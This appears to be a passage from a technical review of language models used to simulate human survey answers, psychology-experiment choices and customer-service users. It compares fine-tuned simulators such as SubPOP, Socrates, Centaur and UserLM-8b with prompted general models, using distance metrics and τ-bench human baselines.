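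The prompted approach is to describe each respondent to a general model and ask for that person's answer. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, did this with GPT-3, a pretrained model. They wrote short "backstories" based on real participants in the American National Election Studies and had GPT-3 predict each person's vote. The simulated vote shares were close to the real ones for most groups, but not for pure independents, who lean towards neither party.

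### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The simplest test is whether a model's most likely answer is also the group's most common one, but this ignores everyone who chose something else. Two teams that fine-tuned models on people's answers used the Wasserstein distance instead: Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, and Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. It measures how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted shares into the real ones. For $n$ ordered options,

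$$W(P, Q) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|F_P(i) - F_Q(i)\right|,$$

where $F_P(i)$ is the share of real people who chose option $i$ or an earlier one, and $F_Q(i)$ is the predicted share. Dividing by $n-1$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. (Suh and colleagues print the formula without this division, but the size of their scores suggests that they scaled them too.)

Suppose a survey asks whether a new law is good, makes no difference or is bad.

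| | Good | No difference | Bad | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Prediction A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Prediction B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.2 |

For prediction A, the running totals are 0.3 and 0.8, against 0.5 and 0.8 in reality, so the distance is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. For B, the totals are 0.3 and 0.6, so the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Both predictions misplace 20% of people, but B's distance is larger because it moves them all the way from "good" to "bad".

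Even a perfect model would show some error, because a survey reaches only a sample of the population. Both teams estimated this error by repeatedly resampling the real respondents and measuring how far each new sample was from the original.

### SubPOP: learning how groups divide

SubPOP is a dataset of how groups of Americans answered survey questions. Its training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question, it gives the share of people who chose each answer in 22 groups, such as Republicans, Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes under $30,000. That makes about 70,000 answer distributions, one for each group on each question.

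The prompt names the group and then gives the question with lettered options. The model's probabilities for the letters are its predicted shares. Training lowers the KL divergence between the real and predicted shares, averaged over questions and groups. The divergence is computed in the direction that makes it large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. With the real shares from the example above, a model that gave 90% to "good" and 5% to each alternative would have a divergence of 0.52, even though "good" was the most common answer. A model that gave each option a third would have a divergence of 0.07.

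Suh and colleagues also tried training on only each group's most common answer. This barely reduced Llama-2-7B's average distance on new questions, from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the share of each group that chose each answer reduced it to 0.106.

The two test sets were OpinionQA, about 500 questions from Pew surveys that SubPOP's training data leaves out, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The table gives each model's distance from real answers with its best-scoring prompt, averaged over the 22 groups.

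| Model | Pew, prompted | Pew, fine-tuned | GSS, prompted | GSS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Prompted Llama-2-7B was barely better than giving every option an equal share. After fine-tuning, it beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model on both surveys. The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 46%, but the averages in the table give reductions of 32% to 42%. The best fine-tuned model was still about three times as far from the real answers as a resample was.

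However, the prompted models were weak baselines. Suh and colleagues didn't test any leading closed model this way, so the results don't show that fine-tuning beat the best prompted simulators available in early 2025.

The SubPOP results for an assistant model fit the evidence that assistant training makes simulation worse. When prompted, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 on the Pew questions, far worse than giving each answer an equal share, because it tended to put most of its probability on one answer letter. Fine-tuning almost fixed this, lowering the distance to 0.109. But on the GSS questions the fine-tuned chat model's distance was 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned pretrained model, so some of the damage reappeared on less familiar questions.

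### New groups and new topics

A model could improve on these tests by learning how Americans in general answer surveys and ignoring the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues checked for this by giving the model one group's label and comparing its predictions with another group's answers, which is like testing USP or HumanLM with the wrong person's profile. Among real people, two groups' answers differ more when their education levels are further apart. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, though its training data contained only two education groups. Before fine-tuning, the model's predictions showed no such pattern.

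The fine-tuned model also did well with groups it had not trained on. SubPOP has no age groups, but for people aged 18 to 29 the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Resampled respondents scored 0.023, so fine-tuning closed

$$\frac{0.185 - 0.096}{0.185 - 0.023} \approx 55\%$$

of the gap between prompting and the best achievable score. The average was 45% for the four age groups and 47% for the groups in the training data. The gain was much smaller for people whose race was listed as "other", at 28%, and for Orthodox Christians, at 30%. The "other" label covers people of very different backgrounds, so it gives the model little to work with.

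The improvement also depended on the topic. For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning cut the distance by 67% on a survey about trust in science but by only 24% on one about guns, possibly because the training surveys include one on Covid and scientists but none devoted to guns. Fine-tuning still helped on guns, but researchers studying a new topic should expect a smaller improvement than the averages suggest.

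More data would help, but with diminishing returns, since a quarter of SubPOP already produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral-7B's distance from real answers to 0.07. That would take about 80,000 questions with the same 22 groups, and the distance would still be more than twice that of a resample of the real answers.

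### Socrates: learning from one answer at a time

Kolluri and colleagues trained their models on individual answers instead of group shares. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social-science experiments. The experiments come from TESS, a US government-funded programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples. In a typical experiment, each participant reads one of several versions of a text and then answers questions. In one, participants read about a $40,000 electric car and rated their first reaction from 1 to 5.

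Each training example contains a person's demographic details, the text they read and the question, and the model learns to predict the number they chose. The examples don't include the share of a group that chose each number, but the model can learn these shares from individual answers. If half of the people with a certain profile choose 1, the model minimizes its loss by giving 1 a probability of 0.5.

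The researchers trained two assistant models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. They call the trained models Socrates. The table gives the distance from real answers and the accuracy for individuals, which is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Model | Distance (lower is better) | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates-Qwen-14B | 0.151 | 69.5% |
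| Socrates-Llama-8B | 0.153 | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o, with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Llama3-8B, prompted | 0.219 | 70.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Resampled real participants | 0.125 | – |

With the simplest prompt, Socrates-Qwen-14B was 26% closer to people's answers than the same model before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o. These are the paper's main figures, but the lead over GPT-4o was only 6% when GPT-4o was given examples. Telling the original Qwen model to reason before answering produced about 70% of the improvement that fine-tuning did. A developer who compared fine-tuning only with a plain prompt would therefore overestimate its advantage over prompting.

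Fine-tuning helped much more when the training data included part of the same study. In separate tests with Llama3-8B, it cut the distance by 65% when the model predicted answers to a new version of the text, by 44% for a new question within a known study, and by 30% for an entirely new study. For new versions of the text, the model's predictions were closer to the real answers than a resample of the participants was. Kolluri and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers fine-tune on data they already have. In studies the model had partly seen, performance levelled off after training on about 10% of the participants, so a small pilot might be enough.

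The distance doesn't directly measure whether a treatment changes people's answers, which is what most experimenters want to know. Suppose a message persuades 5% of people to switch from "no" to "yes". The real answers with and without the message are then only 0.05 apart, a third of Socrates's average error. Socrates could still predict the effect if it made the same error in both cases, but it could also get the direction wrong. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompted models got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time. They don't report the equivalent figure for Socrates.

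### Keeping disagreement within a group

Socrates predicts group responses better than GPT-4o does, but individual responses worse. As on HumanLM's benchmark, a model that reproduces people's disagreements can score lower on individuals than one that gives everyone the same answer. In an example from the paper, five of ten similar men answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Accuracy gives partial credit for close answers, so a model that always answers 1 scores 60%, while one that gives the three answers in the right proportions scores 54%.

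The prompted GPT-4o's answers do cluster towards the middle, and in this case fine-tuning restored the missing variety. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of answers was 0.154 for GPT-4o, 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Socrates-Llama-8B. Sampling settings don't explain GPT-4o's narrower spread, since the researchers used a more random setting for it than for Socrates.

A model could produce varied answers overall while having every conservative give one answer and every liberal another. Kolluri and colleagues also measured the distance separately for each demographic group, and fine-tuning Llama3-8B reduced it in all of them, from 9% for people who lean Democrat to 70% for those with incomes below $5,000. SubPOP's scores are also distances within groups. Both results are good evidence that fine-tuning can preserve disagreement within a group, provided that the training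 data contains it. SubPOP's attempt to train on the most common answers, which leave out that disagreement, failed.

Kolluri and colleagues also reversed the trade-off by using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one likelier than the other. The preferred answer was the one the person gave, and the other came from someone with a different profile. The resulting Qwen model had the highest individual accuracy of any model tested, at 74.0%, but its distance was 0.181, worse than plain GPT-4o's.

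General models can also lose variety on tasks that don't involve opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a verbal fluency task, in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many produced a plausible number of words on average, but none captured the full range of human variation, and neither did combinations of several models.

A model can predict the correct share of people giving each answer and still simulate unrealistic individuals. SubPOP and Socrates predict each answer without knowing the person's other answers. Suppose half of a group supports a tax, and the same half supports a new railway. If a developer used these models to simulate the group, a quarter of the simulated people would support both policies, instead of half. The totals for each question would be correct, but half of the simulated people would support only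 one of the policies, which nobody in the real group does. This matters little for a poll, but it matters a great deal when a simulated user's views have to stay consistent over ten turns.

### Centaur: predicting the next choice

Centaur uses a person's earlier behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on Psych-101, which covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments span subjects including gambling, memory, learning and planning. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, giving the instructions and then every choice in order.

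As with UserLM-8b, the model learns to predict only the human's part of the text. The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, left its weights unchanged, and trained small added components, called adapters, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues first held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. They then tested the model on tasks that differed more and more from the training data. They report the average of $-\log P$ over people's choices, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to each choice. The table converts these averages back to typical probabilities, so an average of 0.44 becomes $e^{-0.44} \approx 64\%$.

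| Test | Centaur | Llama, no fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A known task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The psychological models are equations researchers developed for particular kinds of task, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the known experiments. In the second test, the task was the same as in the training data but involved magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the third, participants chose among three gambles. Psych-101 has tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The psychological model was a weak baseline in this third test because it gave people's choices a probability of only 38%, little better than the 33% from guessing.

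The logical reasoning test was the furthest from the training data, and Centaur's result there is less impressive than its lead over Llama suggests. The questions were based on a US law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, giving each answer a probability of 20% would have done about as well. Even across familiar tasks, Centaur captures anywhere from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in human behaviour, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025).

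All of these tests gave Centaur a real person's previous choices. Binz and colleagues also let it complete three experiments by itself, with each choice depending on its own earlier ones. In a gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, some plan ahead and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants included all three kinds. This is better evidence of realistic variety than a correct average would be, because a model could produce that average by simulating the same typical participant every time.

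### Shortcuts and explanations

Because Centaur reads a person's earlier choices, it might predict the next one without understanding the task. Suppose people choosing between two slot machines stay with the same machine 80% of the time. A model that knew only this habit would have an average $-\log P$ of

$$-(0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2) \approx 0.50,$$

which is better than the psychological models' overall average of 0.56. It would achieve this without reading the instructions or noticing who won what. Researchers can test for such a shortcut by removing the instructions or replacing them with contradictory ones. If the predictions hardly change, the model is probably relying on patterns in the choices.

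Some of the original tests are weak evidence against this possibility. A habit learned in the spaceship task would carry over to the magic carpet version, since only the story changed. The sessions that Centaur completed by itself are stronger evidence, because a simple tendency to repeat choices would not produce human-like exploration. In the third of those experiments, the task was to predict an opponent's behaviour in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human opponents but only 35% of the time about artificial ones whose behaviour had matching statistics. A model that tracked only simple statistics should have done equally well with both. Human participants were also worse at predicting the artificial opponents.

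Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that this explains anything. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour makes Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Two systems can reach the same answers by different processes, and a network's 70 billion weights don't show which process it uses. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the related question of whether fine-tuning yields a general model of human behaviour or just "a more specialized mimic".

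Binz and colleagues describe a predictive model as a first step towards a theory, and give an example of how Centaur could help to build one. In one experiment, people chose between two options that experts of differing reliability had rated. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, proposed that people switch between two simple rules: count the positive ratings, or follow the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly but this explanation had not. In many of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other option had more positive ratings. The researchers therefore replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules. The resulting model was as accurate as Centaur, and people could understand it.

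That is a reasonable answer to the criticism that Centaur explains nothing, though the researchers came up with the explanation themselves and used Centaur only to find where to look. The possibility of shortcuts is a more serious problem for user simulation, because a simulator doesn't need to explain people, but one that relies on shortcuts learned from familiar tasks could fail without warning when a developer changes the task.

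### Have prompted models caught up?

GPT-4o is now an old model to compare against. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested newer general models and their own specialised simulator, OSim, on SocSci210.

| Model | Score on SocSci210 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 77.2 |
| Best of the other specialised simulators, including HumanLM and UserLM-8b | 75.2 |
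| OSim | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 73.6 |

The best prompted models scored higher than OSim, even though OSim's training data included 2.6 million responses from SocSci210. But the test used at most 100 items, so gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The scores in the table also span less than five points, and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter assistant is not far behind.

More importantly, the score measures how well a model matches individual respondents, not groups. In the 2025 study, Socrates was already less accurate than GPT-4o for individuals, though it better predicted the share of people giving each answer. A model can also raise its individual score by giving safe answers near the middle. The 2026 comparison doesn't include Socrates or report the distance between real and predicted shares. It shows that strong prompted models are at least as good as specialised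 ones at guessing one person's rating, but it doesn't show which would better predict how a group's answers divide.

Newer models may also have an unfair advantage on this test, because the TESS studies are public and their results may be in the models' training data. A survey conducted after all the models were trained would avoid this problem.

Fine-tuning is most likely to keep its advantage when a researcher has unpublished answers from the same study. General models can't have been trained on those answers, and Kolluri and colleagues found the largest gains in this setting. But they didn't test GPT-4o on new versions of a known study, and a general model could also use the unpublished answers if the researcher put them in its prompt.

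## A comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks

A model can predict survey answers or single chat messages well and still be a poor simulated user, because a user has to pursue a goal through a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in March 2026, tests how well models do this by giving them the same tasks as people.

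The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant serves customers of an airline or an online shop. Each of the 165 tasks (50 airline, 115 retail) gives the customer a written instruction. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer would exchange only the thermostat. The assistant can look up and change records in a database and must follow company rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

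τ-bench normally has a language model play the customer. The Carnegie Mellon team replaced it with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The team then had 31 models play the same customers: 18 proprietary general models, nine open general models and four specialised ones. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

### The User-Sim Index

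The researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Component | What it compares with people |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, dashes, repetition, speaking as if one were the service agent |
| Information pattern | Length of the first message, how much comes in the first two, identifiers per message |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions, pushback |
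| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan |
| Survey | Ratings of the assistant after the conversation |
| Outcome | How often the assistant succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty |

The first four components use the Dice coefficient. If a behaviour has an average rate of $M$ among simulated customers and $H$ among people, the score is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

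GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives

$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 15.3}{49.0 + 15.3} \approx 47.6.$$

Each component is the average of several such scores. Each score depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so 1% against 3% scores 50, as does 20% against 60%.

For the survey component, people and simulators rated the assistant on measures such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average difference between people's and simulators' answers from 1.

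The outcome component uses the expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty bands and compared the assistant's success rates within each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\left|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in band $b$ and $N$ the total. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An assistant that solves 90% and 30% of them with people, but 80% and 40% with a simulator, has the same overall success rate of 60% with both. The ECE is still 0.10, because the simulator misjudges each kind of task by ten points.

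The index is the plain average of the six components, with the last two also multiplied by 100:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Survey}\right).$$

### Specialised models against general ones

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another. The best simulator, a prompted open model called DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

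| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Survey | Outcome | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| CoSER-8B (specialised) | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
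| UserLM-8b (specialised) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |
| HumanLike-7B (specialised) | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 59.8 |
| HumanLM-opinion (specialised) | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 46.9 |

All four specialised models scored below Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, so size doesn't explain their poor results. HumanLike-7B, which appears from its full name to be a fine-tuned version of that Qwen model, scored almost ten points lower.

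CoSER-8B, trained to play characters from literature, scored much closer to Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the difference between them comes from the survey, and filling in a form about an assistant is an odd task for a model trained for role-play. Without the survey, CoSER-8B averages 68.0 and Qwen2.5-7B averages 68.8. Excluding the survey slightly lowers UserLM-8b's average, to 60.9.

Prompted models' scores also ranged widely, from 59.2 for Claude Opus 4 to 76.0. UserLM-8b scored higher than five of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulator that came closest to real users on coding in the tests by Mehri and colleagues. Newer models weren't reliably better, since the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. A simulator that works well in one setting, or a newer version of it, may not work well in another.

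### How the simulated customers went wrong

General models tended to be too tidy and too helpful. Among people, 29.0% of messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the assistant asked for the customer's name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the task, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

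GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. Some of these messages were theatrical, such as one in which the simulated customer, trying to exchange a luggage set, wondered whether they were "cursed with bad luck". When things went wrong, people were more likely to repeat themselves bluntly or complain, while simulators were more likely to try another approach. GPT-4o changed plan in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

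UserLM-8b had different problems. It sometimes took on the service agent's role. It rarely sounded unsure (3.0% of messages), and it sounded certain in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It also used 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

The researchers argue that supplying so many details makes an assistant's job too easy, because the assistant never has to work with incomplete information. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but less so for UserLM-8b, since the assistant did worse with UserLM-8b than with people. The identifier count comes from a pattern search that doesn't check whether an order number is correct. UserLM-8b is known to invent details, and an invented order number would send the assistant to the wrong record.

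UserLM-8b did better on reactions to errors, where its score of 80.0 was the third highest of the 31. But the researchers counted words of frustration, blame and changing course in every message, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. The score therefore shows that UserLM-8b used such language about as often as people did, but not whether it used it at the right moments.

### Easier than people, or harder

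The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks when the users were people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general models, reaching 77.8% with some, and lower with all four specialised models.

The Carnegie Mellon team attributes that last result to the specialised models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions, rather than to greater realism. Naous and colleagues had interpreted the assistant's lower success with UserLM-8b on maths and coding as a sign that realistic users are harder to help. If realism also made the customer-service tasks harder, the specialised models should resemble people in how they share information and ask for clarification. But UserLM-8b, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM-opinion had the three lowest scores of all 31 simulators on sharing information, and HumanLM-opinion also had the lowest on clarification.

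*CUEing User Simulators* provides stronger evidence than low similarity that the simulators caused the failures. It reused the same human conversations and attributed 75% of the failures in UserLM's conversations to UserLM itself. However, the assistant's success rates with UserLM-8b differ between the two studies. An ECE of 0.14 means that its overall success rate was at most about 14 points from the human figure, so it must have been near 50% or higher. *CUEing User Simulators* found only 22%, but it used a newer version of the benchmark, and the simulator's settings may also have differed. Either way, the assistant's success rate with UserLM-8b depends heavily on how researchers run the simulator.

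Small general models can have the same problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3.5-9B played the customer without any simulator training, the assistant's success was 14.9 points below the human figure. The study also shows that specialised training doesn't have to make a simulator worse at these tasks. With the survey left out of the index, leaving five components, the study's MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2 and OSim, which Zhou and colleagues had not tuned for these tasks, scored 80.4. DeepSeek-V3.1's original results average 76.4 on the same components, and people's average 91.7.

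### Trying to fix it with a better prompt

The Carnegie Mellon team tried to correct the behavior of a general model, GPT-5 mini, with a new prompt on 50 of the tasks. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

Some behaviour improved. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on these tasks, and less of the information came at the start. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Emotional messages became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

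This test used one prompt and one model, and the researchers say it doesn't show that prompting can't work. Later results are mixed. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports index scores for several ways of making simulated customers less cooperative. The "Fragment" method raised the retail score from 72.0 to 79.6 and the airline score from 67.5 to 72.0. Others, including an "Emotional" customer, scored below the default on both.

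Detailed information about a particular person may help more than general advice about people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o profiles of each user's knowledge, preferences and writing habits. With the profiles, the correlation between ratings of assistants in the simulated conversations and real users' ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 on maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 on document writing. However, the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, and a developer simulating new users has no such conversations to draw on.

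### How far to trust the comparison

The people in the study were also playing a part. They had no money at stake and no real suitcase to exchange, so they may have been more patient than actual customers. They could also misread the script describing what they wanted, a mistake actual customers can't make. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on retail tasks, *Lost in Simulation*. They examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the person alone for 62.2% of them. *CUEing User Simulators* put people's share at only 21% in the Carnegie Mellon conversations, so these figures depend a lot on how researchers assign blame. But if misreading is common, assistants would do better with real customers than the 63.6% suggests.

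The researchers also used GPT-5 to filter the human conversations, keeping only those in which it judged that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and had not invented facts. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the human data is probably missing some genuine but careless or eccentric customers.

Task success is a rough measure because participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Part of the disagreement comes from requests that company rules forbid, since a correct refusal may pass the check but doesn't give the customer what they wanted. *CUEing User Simulators* notes that the benchmark's developers have since removed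 several of the tasks, leaving 483 of the 495 human conversations usable.

The index gives the group of measures covering dashes and politeness the same weight as whether the assistant succeeds, although a developer testing an assistant cares far more about success. HumanLM-opinion's average is raised by its score of 80.8 on outcomes, even though it simulated customers very poorly by every other measure. The Dice scores also exaggerate small differences in rare behaviour. In the prompting experiment, emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, a drop of about six messages in a thousand, and the score for that behaviour fell from 100 to 70.

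Because the behavioural scores compare averages, a simulator can also score well when its individual customers behave unlike real ones. If one simulated customer in seven were polite in every message and the others never were, the politeness score would be nearly perfect. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested how much this matters by breaking simulators in ten ways, such as telling them to approve faulty work or giving them a different goal from the real user's. A good measure should reliably give the broken simulators lower scores. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the faults, while three other sets of measures detected five or six each.

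In those tests, people created websites, games and other files with an assistant, so the index might do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed for. The same study compared six simulators, and MIMESIS-9B, which had done very well on τ-bench, came last. It scored 82 out of 100 for matching the behaviour of users as a group but only 61 for preserving each user's goal, requirements and character. It had less information about each user than some of the other simulators, which may partly explain its result. Still, a simulator can score high on the User-Sim Index and simulate many individuals wrongly.

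The ranking is somewhat more reliable than the scores. When the Carnegie Mellon team repeated the test for five general simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, their order stayed much the same. But none of the four specialised models had been trained to play a customer with a script. UserLM-8b was trained on one-line summaries of what chatbot users wanted, and HumanLM-opinion on Reddit users' reactions to personal disputes. The results are therefore a good reason not to use these four models on τ-bench, but weak evidence against fine-tuning models to simulate users in general.

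### The same simulator in ordinary chat

UserLM-8b looks much better on the kind of conversation it was trained for. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four turns on one task, such as planning a trip or writing a job application. They summarised each task in under 20 words and had simulators attempt it with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. Besides UserLM-8b, they tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3, each prompted to act either as "a human user" or as a persona suited to the task.

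A language model labelled what each message asked for, what feedback it gave and what personal details the user revealed, and a separate classifier labelled emotions. The researchers compared the labels using the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|P(c) - Q(c)\right|,$$

which is the share of labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If 90% of real messages and 60% of simulated ones contained no feedback, and there were only one other category, the distance would be 30%. The table gives these distances as percentages, with the generic persona for the prompted models. The last column is the Wasserstein distance between the numbers of words that users wrote per conversation.

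| Simulator | Requests | Feedback | Emotion | Personal details | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 510 |
| Gemma 3 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 | 209 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 268 |

UserLM-8b was closest to people on every measure in the table. The prompted models praised the assistant far too often and talked too much about themselves. Giving them a tailored persona made them talk about themselves even more, raising GPT-5.2's distance on personal details from 58.0 to 91.5. With such a persona, GPT-5.2 averaged 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users.

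UserLM-8b's lead is probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Many of the test conversations come from WildChat, the source of UserLM-8b's training data, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also applied the UserLM-8b developers' output filters, which reject any message longer than 25 words, but set no such limit for the prompted models. The filter was largely responsible for keeping UserLM-8b's messages short, and real users' messages were short too, averaging about 21 words. The filter doesn't explain the lead on feedback as easily, since praise fits within 25 words.

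UserLM-8b also had clear weaknesses. It ranked fourth of the seven simulators at matching how many turns people took. Its vocabulary was much less varied than people's, while that of the prompted models was too varied. It was the worst at capturing how emotion differs between subjects. For example, it did not reproduce the greater sadness that real users expressed when writing songs and poems than when asking for music recommendations.

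One conversation shows why the same model can do well in chat and badly in customer service. The real user wanted a diagnosis for a diabetic patient with a fever and a cough, but the summary left out these details, so UserLM-8b made up a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. That is a reasonable substitute in a study of how people generally ask about health, but a simulated customer who made up an order would invalidate the test.

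### Which people does a simulator resemble?

All the human scores so far are for people as a single group. Seshadri and colleagues instead compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for most groups and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the assistant, and for the main comparison it was also the simulated customer.

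| Participants | Assistant's success rate | ECE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

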